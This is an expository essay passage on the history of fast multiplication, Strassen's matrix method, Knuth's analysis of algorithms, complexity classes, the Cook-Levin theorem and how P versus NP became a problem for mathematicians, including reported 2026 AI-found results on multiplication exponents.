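In the autumn of 1960, at a seminar he ran at Moscow State University, Kolmogorov conjectured that multiplying two n-digit numbers takes at least some constant times n<sup>2</sup> steps. The school method takes about that many, since it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Mathematicians had believed for millennia that this method was the fastest, according to *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers* (Murtagh, 2026). Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student at the seminar, refuted the conjecture within a week.

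To compute 23 × 41, the school method multiplies 2 × 4, 2 × 1, 3 × 4 and 3 × 1. Karatsuba's method needs only three multiplications: 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3, and (2+3) × (4+1) = 25. The last is the sum of all four school products, so subtracting 8 and 3 leaves 14, the sum of the middle two. The answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. For longer numbers, the method splits each number in half, treats the halves as digits, and multiplies them in the same way. Doubling the length therefore triples the work rather than quadrupling it, and the total is O(n<sup>1.585</sup>), where 1.585 is log<sub>2</sub>3. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes about 59,000 single-digit multiplications instead of about a million.

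Kolmogorov explained the method at the next meeting and then ended the seminar. He was one of the century's greatest mathematicians, and he had been wrong about how fast numbers can be multiplied. Such an error about primary-school arithmetic was a good reason to take the new subject seriously.

Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen went much further in 1971 with the fast Fourier transform. *What AI math is like* (vitalik, 2026) gives 1234 × 5678 as an example. Multiplying the digits without carrying gives the columns 5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52 and 32, and carrying turns these into 7,006,652. Most of the columns are sums of several digit products. A Fourier transform converts each number's list of digits into a new list, so that one only has to multiply the matching entries of the two new lists. Reversing the transform on the results gives the columns. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley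 and John Tukey published in 1965, converts N values in about N log N operations.

Schönhage and Strassen multiplied n-digit integers in O(n log n log log n) time and conjectured, largely on aesthetic grounds, that the best possible time was n log n. Martin Fürer, who beat their method in 2007, told Quanta Magazine that "the mathematics of basic things at the end always turns out to be elegant". His paper *Faster Integer Multiplication* (2009) notes that a matching lower bound had been proved only under restrictive conditions. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached n log n in 2019, and the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective mathematics journals, published their proof in 2021.

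In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model found a multiplication method that beats n log n. Its bound is O(n(log n)<sup>1−κ</sup>) for a fixed κ greater than zero. *Bipartite Carrier Compression and Machine-Certified Bounds in Schönhage Trilinear Multiplication Tensors* (Dağlı, Dağlı and Dağlı, 2026) set out to improve that bound. As vitalik explains it, the model's algorithm arranges the digits in a grid with many dimensions, each a different prime number long. It does the small Fourier transforms along all the dimensions at once, which breaks the work into huge batches of a simpler operation, the Walsh transform. The algorithm can do each batch with slightly less work than doing its transforms one by one. Even faster methods followed within weeks.

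Nobody will use this algorithm to multiply numbers, because its constant factors are so large that it is faster only for inputs too big to occur in practice. Big-O notation leaves out constant factors, and Knuth was already criticising this aspect of theory in the early 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October, but expected some of their ideas to be useful once mathematicians understood them.

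The fast Fourier transform is not optimal either. On 24 November OpenAI released a proof that the Fourier transform can be computed in about N√(log N) operations, ignoring factors that grow more slowly than any fixed power of log N. Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the result applies to circuits in which each gate forms a weighted sum of two earlier values. The proof includes a matching lower bound, which settles the question for these circuits.

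### Strassen and the multiplication of matrices

An n-by-n matrix is a table of numbers with n rows and n columns. To find one entry of the product of two such matrices, the standard method multiplies each number in a row of the first by the corresponding number in a column of the second and adds the results, which takes n multiplications. The product has n<sup>2</sup> entries, so the method takes n<sup>3</sup> multiplications in all. In 1969 Strassen published a faster method in "Gaussian elimination is not optimal". The title refers to the standard way of solving systems of linear equations, which his method is also faster than.

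Strassen multiplied two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d) and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the top right entry of their product is af + bh. Strassen calculates it as a(f−h) + (a+b)h, where the ah terms cancel. Each of those two products also helps with another entry, and seven such products are enough for all four entries. The letters can also stand for matrices, so one can cut large matrices into quarters and multiply the quarters the same way. For matrices with 1,024 rows, this reduces the number of multiplications from about 1.07 billion to 282 million. For n-by-n matrices, the method takes O(n<sup>2.81</sup>) operations.

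Researchers write ω for the smallest exponent that any method can approach. It is at least 2, because any method has to write down n<sup>2</sup> entries. Decades of work brought the upper bound down, eventually in very small steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, for example, lowered it from 2.37287 to 2.37286. By 2024 the bound was about 2.371, and many experts believed that ω was 2.

They were wrong. OpenAI released a proof on 2 October 2026 that ω is at most 9/4, and on 24 November a proof that it is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the argument for the lower bound. If an algorithm beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, one could use it to repeatedly shrink a kind of network that tests whether the words in a list are all different. But a separate theorem sets a minimum size for such networks, so the algorithm can't exist.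 The theorem about ω holds over every field, meaning every number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. OpenAI also proved it in the computer-checked language Lean.

Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, found the lower bound more shocking than the answer, because he had never expected proving ω > 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that ω was 2, but he had never seen a strong argument for it. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that two outside mathematicians noticed that OpenAI's paper also bounds the size of Boolean circuits that test whether n items are all different. The bound is n times a power of log n, while earlier bounds for problems of this kind were only proportional to n.

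Human theorists quickly began simplifying the proof of the upper bound. OpenAI's proof gave no explicit algorithm, but Amir Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) provided one in late October. Three days later, Pass's *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gave a self-contained proof that cuts matrices into blocks and applies an identity repeatedly, much as Strassen had done.

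Experts were wrong about Kolmogorov's n<sup>2</sup>, about n log n, and about the exponent 2. Each time, they had guessed a plausible lower bound on what any algorithm would need but had not proved it. Experience with known algorithms was evidently a poor guide to unknown ones, which is a good reason to treat lower bounds as a mathematical question.

### Knuth's case to mathematicians

Knuth made his case mainly through a very long textbook. The first three volumes of *The Art of Computer Programming* appeared in 1968, 1969 and 1973. The first begins with more than a hundred pages of mathematics, including harmonic numbers, binomial coefficients and generating functions, before data structures. Knuth graded the exercises for difficulty from 0 to 50 and marked those that needed more mathematics. The first edition included Fermat's Last Theorem, then unproved, as an exercise graded 50.

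In September 1970, five months after Forsythe's memo about mathematicians' lack of interest, Knuth gave an invited lecture on the analysis of algorithms at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Nice. He discussed Euclid's algorithm, a method more than two thousand years old for finding the largest whole number that divides two others. The ordinary version takes about n<sup>2</sup> steps for n-digit numbers. Knuth showed that a version using fast multiplication takes O(n (log n)<sup>5</sup> log log n) steps, and Schönhage improved this bound the next year. The example was shrewd because every mathematician in the audience knew the algorithm, and probably very few thought there was anything left to learn about it.

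Knuth described how the two fields help each other in "Computer Science and Its Relation to Mathematics", a 1974 essay in the *American Mathematical Monthly*. He wrote that computer science gets its methods of proof and calculation from mathematics, and he had been surprised by how much of the mathematics he needed was discrete. In return, computers produce data that can suggest or refute conjectures, and work on algorithms encourages mathematicians to construct objects instead of only proving that they exist. He thought the most important benefit to mathematics was a supply of new problems, which could revive branches that had run short of ideas. He also argued that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer.

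Knuth gave a small demonstration of that last point in a 1979 talk, published the following year. He took a proof in Errett Bishop's book on constructive analysis, about approximating functions by polynomials, and rewrote it as a program. While working out what the program should do, he noticed that one of Bishop's corollaries was false for a space with only one point. The error was easy to repair, but he found it only because he was trying to state every step as an instruction.

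Computer scientists honoured Knuth before mathematicians gave the field a prize of its own. The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Turing Award in 1974, chiefly for the analysis of algorithms and his books. In his award lecture, published as Knuth (1974), *Computer Programming as an Art*, he joked that computing had become a science simply by calling itself "computer science". The International Mathematical Union gave its first Nevanlinna Prize, for mathematical work on information science, to Robert Tarjan in 1982. The citation, quoted on the CCC Blog, praises his near-optimal algorithms and "algorithmic analyses of striking profundity".

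### Algorithmic thinking

In his 1974 essay, Knuth treated computer science as a neighbour of mathematics rather than a branch of it. He saw mathematics as more concerned with theorems, infinite processes and static relationships, and computer science with algorithms, finite constructions and things that change. By 1979 he suspected that the difference lay in how people think.

To test this, he took nine mathematics books from his shelves and studied the first result on page 100 of each. He chose all the books before looking and kept every result. The sample included a calculus problem about the quickest path between two points, a theorem about fields and a page of his own first volume. He identified nine kinds of reasoning, such as manipulating formulas and generalising, rather than a single kind of mathematical thinking. He thought computer scientists used most of them too, except, notably,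 reasoning about infinity.

Knuth found almost no sign in the nine pages of a habit he thought typical of computer scientists, that of keeping track of how things change as a process runs. The instruction "n := n + 1" changes the value of n, so a programmer has to know what is true at each moment and what should happen next. Mathematicians normally keep the value of a symbol fixed. Knuth pointed out that even von Neumann and his colleagues did not quite have the idea of assigning a new value in their early notes on programming.

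Knuth knew his evidence was thin. He sampled no computer science books and filled in the row for algorithmic thinking from his own impressions. He also cited a psychologist's data on two programming courses. Scores on a quantitative aptitude test did not correlate with grades among 135 intended computer science majors, but did among 35 social science majors, with a correlation of about 0.4. Knuth said that many hypotheses could explain this. One is that the computer science students had similar scores, which would hide any correlation.

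Still, Knuth proposed that computer science had spread to almost all universities in twenty years because the algorithmic thinkers among the world's scientists "never before had a home". On this view, a computer science department had its own reason to exist, however many theorems its members proved, and Knuth did not need mathematicians to accept it as part of their field. He did want them to find its problems interesting, so he solved some of those problems with mathematics they already knew.

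## Computational complexity and NP-completeness

Knuth's methods measure how much time or memory a particular algorithm uses. Computational complexity studies how much a problem requires, whatever algorithm one uses. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, two mathematicians at General Electric, gave the field its name and many of its basic definitions in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (1965), published in the *Transactions of the American Mathematical Society*. Turing had divided infinite sequences of digits into those a machine can compute and those it can't. Hartmanis and Stearns divided the computable ones further, by how fast a machine can print them.

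### More time solves more problems

Let T be a function that sets a time limit, such as T(n) = n<sup>2</sup>. A sequence of 0s and 1s belongs to the class S<sub>T</sub> if some Turing machine prints the first n digits of the sequence within T(n) steps, for every n. Hartmanis and Stearns gave their machines several tapes because that is closer to how real computers work. A machine with one tape can print the same sequence in at most the square of the time.

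Constant factors make no difference to these classes. Given any machine, one can build another that packs two neighbouring symbols into each square and does two of the old machine's steps in one. Repeating this makes it four times as fast, then eight. Faster hardware therefore does not change the classes, although Forsythe had thought that computers were changing too quickly for anyone to build a theory of them.

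The main theorem states that machines given enough extra time can print more sequences. Its proof adapts Turing's diagonal argument. No algorithm can tell in general which machines keep to a time limit such as n<sup>2</sup>, but one can attach a clock to every machine and make it print only 0s once it misses a deadline. A machine that meets all its deadlines prints the same digits as before, so the list of clocked machines covers every sequence that can be printed within the limit. Unlike some of Turing's machines, none of the clocked machines ever stalls.

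A machine D can work down the list, simulating each machine to find one of its digits and printing the opposite digit in the same place. D's sequence then differs from every sequence in the class, so D must be slower than the limit allows.

How much slower depends on how long the simulation takes. D has a fixed number of tapes but has to imitate machines with any number of them, so simulating the ith machine for T(n) steps takes about C<sub>i</sub> × T(n)<sup>2</sup> steps, where C<sub>i</sub> depends on the machine. If D's own limit, U(n), grows faster than T(n)<sup>2</sup>, D can print 0s until n is large enough for the simulation to fit within U(n), then print the opposite of the ith machine's digit. For T(n) = n<sup>2</sup>, U(n) = n<sup>5</sup> is enough, because n<sup>4</sup>/n<sup>5</sup> shrinks to zero. The argument also works for yes-or-no problems, and for all the usual powers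 and exponentials. Theorists call the result the time hierarchy theorem. Fred Hennie and Stearns soon reduced T<sup>2</sup> to T log T.

This lower bound covers every possible algorithm, but only for a problem that Hartmanis and Stearns invented for the proof. Sipser (1992) points out in *The History and Status of the P versus NP Question* that such problems have no significance outside the proof. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer applied the theorem to a more natural problem. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell whether two regular expressions describe the same language if the expressions may use a "squared" sign as shorthand for writing something twice.

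Hartmanis and Stearns also applied their classes to familiar numbers. A machine can print the digits of any rational number at one per step. For algebraic numbers, which are the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, n<sup>2</sup> steps are enough to print the first n digits. Some transcendental numbers, which are not roots of any such polynomial, can be printed as fast as the rationals. One has the binary digit 1 in places 1, 2, 6, 24 and so on through the factorials, and 0 everywhere else. Hartmanis and Stearns could not tell whether √2, or any other irrational algebraic number, could be printed that fast, a question that may well interest number theorists.

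### Blum's axioms

In 1967 Manuel Blum stated two axioms for a complexity measure without referring to a machine. They answer the possible objection that everything above is about the steps of one kind of machine. Let Φ(p, x) be the amount of some resource that program p uses on input x.

1. Φ(p, x) has a value exactly when p eventually stops on x.
2. An algorithm can determine, for any p, x and number m, whether Φ(p, x) = m.

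The number of steps satisfies both conditions, since we can run p for m steps and check whether it stops at step m. The amount of tape does too, if we leave it undefined for programs that never stop. A program confined to m squares has only finitely many configurations, so it must either stop or repeat one and run forever. The length of the program is not a complexity measure, because it has a value even when the program never stops.

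Blum proved that any two measures bound each other through some computable function. He also proved that some problems have no best algorithm. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* describes a yes-or-no problem for which any program with running time T can be replaced by one with running time proportional to the logarithm of T. That program can be replaced by a faster one, and so on forever. But the axioms are too general to help much in practice. The function that connects two measures may grow extremely fast, and a theory that holds for every measure cannot distinguish n<sup>2</sup> steps from 2<sup>n</sup>.

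### Why "efficient" came to mean polynomial time

Jack Edmonds needed that distinction to explain why he had proved anything. In 1965, he published an algorithm in the *Canadian Journal of Mathematics* for a problem about graphs. A graph is a set of points (vertices), some of them joined by lines (edges), and the problem is to choose as many edges as possible so that no two share a vertex. Trying every set of edges will solve it, and Edmonds noted, in a digression that Sipser reprints, that people used to questions of existence and finiteness may not take seriously "the existence of a better-than-finite algorithm". But the number of steps needed to try every set grows exponentially with the size of the graph, while the number his algorithm takes grows only as a fixed power of it.

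Alan Cobham had reached the same idea a year earlier by asking why multiplication is harder than addition. He defined the class of functions computable in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the length of the input. He considered this class natural because every general type of computing machine gave the same one.

The practical difference is very large. These are the times at a billion steps a second:

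| Input length n | n<sup>2</sup> steps | Time | 2<sup>n</sup> steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 30 | 900 | 0.9 microseconds | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup> | 40 trillion years |

On a computer twice as fast, an algorithm that takes n<sup>2</sup> steps can handle inputs about 41 percent longer in the same time, while one that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps can handle inputs only one symbol longer.

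Polynomial time also has mathematical advantages. If one polynomial-time algorithm uses another as a subroutine, the combination still takes polynomial time. Moving from several tapes to one may square the running time, but the square of a polynomial is a polynomial. A narrower definition, such as "at most n<sup>2</sup> steps", has neither property.

The standard objection to defining efficient algorithms as polynomial-time ones is that n<sup>100</sup> is a polynomial too. An algorithm that takes n<sup>100</sup> steps needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> steps for an input of length 2, and is slower than a 2<sup>n</sup> algorithm until n is close to 1,000. Rabin raised this difficulty in 1966, when he proposed the same definition and called it "both vague and arbitrary". He replied that existing algorithms took either up to about n<sup>4</sup> steps or at least 2<sup>n</sup>, so it was reasonable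 to draw the line somewhere in between. Edmonds did not want the criterion applied rigidly, because many of the best algorithmic ideas of the day would have failed it.

Rabin's reply is a reasonable defence of a rule of thumb, but it is only as good as his sample, the algorithms people had happened to find by 1966. The definition survived mainly because it was convenient for proving theorems.

### P, NP and reductions

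P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. More exactly, a problem is in NP if it has a polynomial-time checking algorithm that takes an input x and a proposed proof y, whose length is at most some polynomial in the length of x. The algorithm must accept at least one y if the answer for x is yes, and none if the answer is no.

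For example, one can ask whether a graph has a route along its edges that visits every vertex exactly once and returns to the start. With 50 vertices there may be about 3 × 10<sup>62</sup> orders to try, but anyone can check a proposed route by looking up 50 edges. If no such route exists, there may be no short proof of that. Edmonds described a similar idea, in which an assistant may have to "kill himself with work" to find a solution that his supervisor can then easily verify. But Edmonds wanted certificates for both "yes" and "no" answers, which gives a narrower class than NP.

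NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time". A nondeterministic Turing machine, which has the free choice that Rabin and Scott gave to finite automata, can guess y and then check it. Removing this choice never changes which languages finite automata can recognise, but nobody knows whether the same is true of polynomial-time Turing machines. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore y and solve the problem itself. P versus NP is the question of whether every problem in NP is also in P.

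A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. If B is in P, then so is A, because one can translate an instance of A and then solve the resulting instance of B. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A fast algorithm for a single NP-complete problem would therefore prove that P = NP. It is not obvious that any NP-complete problem exists, since infinitely many problems would have to reduce to it, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

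### The Cook-Levin theorem

Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that such problems exist. Cook's example was satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" is true for some choice of values. It is in NP because one can check a proposed choice by evaluating the formula.

The proof that every other problem in NP reduces to satisfiability turns the run of a checking machine into a formula. Suppose the checker takes at most T steps on inputs of length n, where T is a polynomial in n. Its head can't move more than T squares in that time, so the whole run fits into a table with one row for each moment and one column for each square. Each cell records the symbol in that square and, if the head is there, the machine's state.

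A toy checker is enough to show the idea. It has no x, and it accepts a two-digit y if y contains a 1. In state q it moves right past any 0. When it finds a 1 it enters the accepting state A and stays where it is. This is its run on y = 01:

| Step | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, head in q | 1 | blank |
| 1 | 0 | 1, head in q | blank |
| 2 | 0 | 1, head in A | blank |

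Now introduce a Boolean variable for each cell and each possible entry, which is true if the cell has that entry. The toy has three symbols, and in each cell the head is absent, in q or in A. That makes nine possible entries for each of nine cells, or 81 variables. The formula joins four groups of conditions with "and":

- Every cell has exactly one entry.
- The top row contains x, with the head in the starting state on the first square. The squares reserved for y may contain either 0 or 1.
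- Every row follows from the row above by the machine's rules.
- The bottom row contains the accepting state.

The third group of conditions ensures that each row follows from the one above it according to the machine's rules. Because the head moves at most one square per step, each entry depends on only three entries in the row above, the one directly above it and its two neighbours. The top row here contains "0, head in q", "1" and "blank", so square 2 of the next row must contain "1, head in q". The Boolean condition is that square 1 of the top row does not contain "0, head in q", or square 2 does not contain "1", or square 3 is not blank, or square 2 of the next row contains "1, head in q". There is one condition like this for each combination of three entries, and the number of combinations depends on the machine, not on the length of the input.

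Any values that satisfy the formula describe an accepting run, and the y squares in the top row contain a solution. Conversely, every solution gives an accepting run, and therefore values that satisfy the formula. In the toy example, the formula can be satisfied when the y squares hold 01, 10 or 11, but not when they hold 00, because the head is then still in state q in the bottom row.

The table has about T<sup>2</sup> cells, with a fixed number of conditions for most of them, so the formula's length is polynomial in n. A program can write down the formula without knowing whether a solution exists. The proof uses only one property of the original problem, which is that a machine can check its solutions quickly.

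In *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures*, Cook (1971) used separate variables for the symbols, the states and the head position, and let the machine make the guesses. He stated the result for tautologies, formulas that are true for all values of their variables. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its negation is not a tautology.

### From a formula to a graph

Cook next translated formulas into graphs, which is easier if the conditions are shortened first. One can replace the condition above, which has the form "a or b or c or d", with two conditions, "a or b or p" and "not p or c or d", where p is a new variable. If p is false, a or b has to be true, and if p is true, c or d has to be true. Repeating this gives a formula in which every condition, or clause, has at most three parts. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is therefore NP-complete too.

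A clique is a set of vertices in which every two have an edge between them. The clique problem is whether a given graph contains a clique of a given size. Take this formula with three clauses:

(x or y or z) and (not x or not y or z) and (x or not y or not z).

The graph has a vertex for each of the formula's nine parts. An edge joins two vertices unless they come from the same clause or contradict each other, as x and "not x" do. Six of the 27 pairs from different clauses are contradictions, so the graph has 21 edges. The z from the first clause, the z from the second and the x from the third form a clique of three. Making x and z true satisfies the formula, whatever y is.

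This works for any number of clauses, k. If some values satisfy the formula, each clause has at least one true part. Choosing one true part from each clause gives k vertices that don't contradict each other, so they form a clique of size k. Conversely, a clique of size k has exactly one vertex from each clause, because vertices from the same clause have no edges between them. None of its vertices contradict each other, so they can all be true at once, which satisfies the formula. In the impossible formula "(x or x or x) and (not x or not x or not x)", every two vertices from different clauses contradict each other, so the graph has no edges and therefore no clique of size two.

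The new graph has only 3k vertices, so the translation is quick. A fast method for finding cliques would therefore give a fast method for satisfiability, and so for every problem in NP, even though the clique problem has no obvious connection with logic or machines.

### Cook, Karp and Levin

According to the University of Toronto's *Stephen Cook*, Cook earned his doctorate in Harvard's mathematics department with a thesis on the complexity of multiplication. He then spent four years in Berkeley's mathematics department, which, Johnson (2012) writes in *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*, "foolishly denied him tenure". He moved to Toronto's computer science department in 1970 and published his theorem the next year.

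Cook's paper was about programs that prove theorems, which he wanted a theoretical standard for comparing. It shows only a few problems to be equivalent in difficulty. Cook compared the set of tautologies with Turing's undecidable problems, but noted that the diagonal argument apparently could not be adapted to show that this set lies outside P. Sipser explains why the simple version fails. The diagonalising machine would have to run in nondeterministic polynomial time, so a fixed power of n would limit its running time, and it could not simulate all the machines that run for higher powers. Cook still thought it "worth spending considerable effort" to prove the conjecture that the set of tautologies is outside P.

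Richard Karp knew much more about where hard problems came up. He had spent the 1960s on practical optimisation, including the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour of a set of cities). Karp (2010), introducing a reprint of *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, recalled that Cook's paper connected this work to the complexity theory he had been following on the side. He saw at once that many familiar problems were likely to be as universal as satisfiability, and found most of the reductions easy. He remembered first presenting them at an informal seminar in Knuth's house.

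*Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (Karp, 1972) identified 21 NP-complete problems. One was to colour a graph's vertices with a given number of colours so that no edge has the same colour at both ends. Another was to pick numbers from a list that add up to a given total. The paper also seems to have been the first to use the names P and NP. According to *Favorite Theorems* (2005), a post on Lance Fortnow's blog, Cook made the question interesting to logicians and Karp made it important to everyone else. The name "NP-complete" came later. In 1973 Knuth asked experts to vote on "Herculean", "formidable" and "arduous", but "NP-complete" won as a write-in candidate.

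Karp could not classify linear programming (optimising a quantity under linear constraints), primality or graph isomorphism (whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices). Linear programming was shown to be in P in 1979, and primality in 2002. So if P ≠ NP, no reduction could have shown that either of those two problems was NP-complete.

Soviet researchers were already arguing about brute-force search, which they called *perebor*, before Levin worked on it. In 1959 Sergei Yablonsky claimed to have proved that it was unavoidable in designing the smallest circuits. Kolmogorov disputed this, and Sipser observes that Yablonsky's main theorem does not refer to algorithms. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) identifies a similar claim made ten years later, which also depended on what its author meant by eliminating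 search. Researchers recognized the difficulty, but they could not agree on what would count as a proof until they agreed on a definition of eliminating search.

Levin, a student of Kolmogorov, was not much interested in completeness at first, according to his own account, *Hardness of Search Problems*. His favourite result was that every search problem has an algorithm that is as fast as possible, up to a constant factor. The algorithm runs all possible programs at once, giving the first program half of the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, and checks everything they produce. If the hundredth program solves the problem quickly, this takes about 2<sup>100</sup> times as long as running that program alone, which is still a constant factor. So if P = NP, we already have an algorithm that finds solutions in polynomial time whenever they exist, though it is useless in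 practice.

Kolmogorov thought Levin's result on optimal search was too straightforward to publish. He was much more interested in Levin's side remark that every search problem reduces to a tiling problem. The tiling problem is to fill a grid with whole numbers from 1 to 100, given the numbers on the border and a rule about which numbers may be neighbours. A table of a machine's run is also a grid with local rules, so the reduction is close to Cook's proof. Levin found more reductions but considered them of narrow interest, and he wanted to wait until he had one for graph isomorphism or circuit design. Kolmogorov eventually agreed to support the paper on optimal search if Levin included the universal problems.

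Levin published his results in a two-page note, *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (Levin, 1973), which gave six universal problems but no full proofs. He had lectured on them in 1971, before he could have known of Cook's results. In Novosibirsk in the spring of 1972, a mathematician who heard about Levin's results called Trakhtenbrot to say they were a turning point. Few people outside those audiences noticed the work, and Johnson reports that Russian theorists mostly learned the subject from Cook and Karp.

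### Gödel's letter

Gödel asked a question very close to P versus NP fifteen years before Cook's paper. In a letter to von Neumann dated 20 March 1956, he considered machines that decide whether a formula of first-order logic has a proof of length n, and asked how fast the running time of the best possible machine must grow with n.

Searching for a proof of n symbols by trying every string takes exponential time. Gödel noted that if some machine needed only about n or n<sup>2</sup> steps, the consequences would be of the greatest importance. Turing had proved that no machine can decide whether a formula has a proof at all, but a mathematician could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof that short, there would be no point in thinking about the problem further. Machines could then replace mathematicians' thinking about yes-or-no questions, apart from the choice of axioms. Gödel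 considered such a fast machine quite possible, because number theorists had already found methods much faster than trial and error for some finite problems. Most later theorists believe it is impossible. Gödel also asked about testing for primes, and how much one can generally improve on trial and error in combinatorial problems.

According to Johnson, Gödel's letter contains the idea of worst-case running time and a rough idea of the problems that brute force can solve. Gödel was interested in running times of n and n<sup>2</sup>, but did not generalise to polynomial time or mention anything like completeness. The mathematician John Nash got about as far in letters to the US National Security Agency in 1955. He conjectured that breaking almost any sufficiently complex cipher takes time exponential in the length of the key, but did not expect anyone to prove it.

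Von Neumann was well prepared for the question. According to Urquhart's *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory*, he had asked about the complexity of a decision procedure for elementary geometry as early as 1949. But he was dying of cancer. Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions* says he never replied, while Sipser says nobody knows whether he did. Gödel's letter came to light only in the late 1980s and Nash's in 2012, so neither influenced the theory.

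### One question in place of hundreds

Before 1971, people in many fields had problems that seemed to need brute force. Claude Shannon wrote in 1949 that finding the most economical circuit was exceedingly difficult, partly because nobody had a simple mathematical way to describe the possibilities. Operations researchers had similar trouble with routes and timetables. A mathematician could easily see each problem as an isolated difficulty with no theory behind it. Birkhoff had overlooked one of them, finding the shortest Boolean formula, a version of which is among Levin's six universal problems.

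Completeness showed that these problems were all equivalent. Michael Garey and David Johnson's 1979 book listed more than 300 examples, and Karp, in *P Versus NP*, puts the later total in the thousands. Determining whether one of them could be solved efficiently would settle the matter for all of them, so a single question that takes a sentence or two to state now mattered to every application. The question was also close to Hilbert's decision problem, which mathematicians already respected. As Sipser observes, P versus NP amounts to asking whether there is an efficient way to decide if a statement has a short proof.

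The reductions also strengthened the case for P ≠ NP. Because a fast algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for all of them, every failure to find one in scheduling, logic or circuit design was evidence for the same conjecture. This is better evidence than one group's lack of success, though people in different fields can all miss the same idea. Experts had already been wrong in similar guesses about how fast one can multiply numbers and matrices.

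The theory did not show that NP-complete problems are hard in practice. Levin calls that inference a common misinterpretation, because even if P ≠ NP, the hard instances may be extremely rare, and researchers found algorithms that are fast on average for a great many NP-complete problems. In the mid-1970s, Karp tried to explain why rough methods did so well. He could analyse them on random instances, but he had no way to show that random instances resembled real ones.

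No one had even proved that the problems were hard in the worst case. At the 1972 symposium where Karp presented his list to a wider audience, John Hopcroft remarked that, for all anyone knew, every problem in NP could be solved in linear time. He thought it "reasonably safe" to conjecture that nobody would prove within five years that any of the complete problems needs more than quadratic time. Forty years later, Johnson noted that there was still no such proof.

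## P versus NP becomes a problem for mathematicians

By 1991 computer scientists had spent twenty years failing to prove that any NP-complete problem is hard, and some mathematicians outside the field had started to want the answer too. The most prominent was Stephen Smale, who had won a Fields Medal in 1966 for proving the Poincaré conjecture in five dimensions and above, a result about which spaces are really spheres. In *Theory of Computation*, a lecture he gave in Barcelona in June 1991, Smale called P versus NP the most important and most beautiful new problem in mathematics in the second half of the century.

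### Smale's lists and the Clay prize

Smale had reservations about Turing machines, the model of computation used to state P versus NP. They work on discrete symbols, while Newton's method and many other classical algorithms work on real numbers, and he thought that forcing these algorithms into Turing's model destroyed the geometry. With Lenore Blum and Michael Shub, he defined machines that hold a real or complex number as a single object and do arithmetic on it in one step. P versus NP also has a version for these machines. Critics objected that no actual computer can tell whether a real number is exactly zero. Smale replied that Newton had also idealised, by treating matter made of atoms as continuous. Von Neumann had complained in 1948 that the logic of machines was cut off from analysis, and the new machines were one way to reconnect the two.

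A few years later the Russian mathematician Vladimir Arnold, writing for the International Mathematical Union, asked colleagues to propose great problems for the next century, as Hilbert had done in 1900. *Mathematical Problems for the Next Century* (Smale, 1998) listed eighteen. P versus NP was third, and Smale considered it one of the three greatest open problems in mathematics, along with the Riemann hypothesis and the remaining case of the Poincaré conjecture. He sometimes thought of it as "a gift to mathematics from computer science".

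Smale also rewrote the problem to look more like traditional mathematics. In arithmetic modulo 2 the only numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. If 1 means true, the clause "x or y or z" is false only when all three are 0, so it is true exactly when (1+x)(1+y)(1+z) = 0. The three-clause formula that gave the clique example then becomes three equations:

(1+x)(1+y)(1+z) = 0, xy(1+z) = 0 and (1+x)yz = 0.

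Smale stated P versus NP in terms of polynomial equations, which algebraists had been solving for centuries. In his version, P ≠ NP is the conjecture that no polynomial-time algorithm can decide, for every system of polynomial equations modulo 2, whether it has a solution.

Poincaré's conjecture had helped turn manifolds, the higher-dimensional versions of surfaces, from a tool for studying equations into objects of study in their own right. Smale hoped that the polynomial-time algorithm might also become an object of study in its own right.

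In May 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered a million dollars each for solutions to seven problems, including P versus NP. Cook wrote the official statement of P versus NP. The institute's scientific advisers, Alain Connes, Arthur Jaffe, Andrew Wiles and Edward Witten, chose the seven problems. None of the four was a computer scientist, so they had no professional reason to favour computing.

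### Why it is a problem about mathematics

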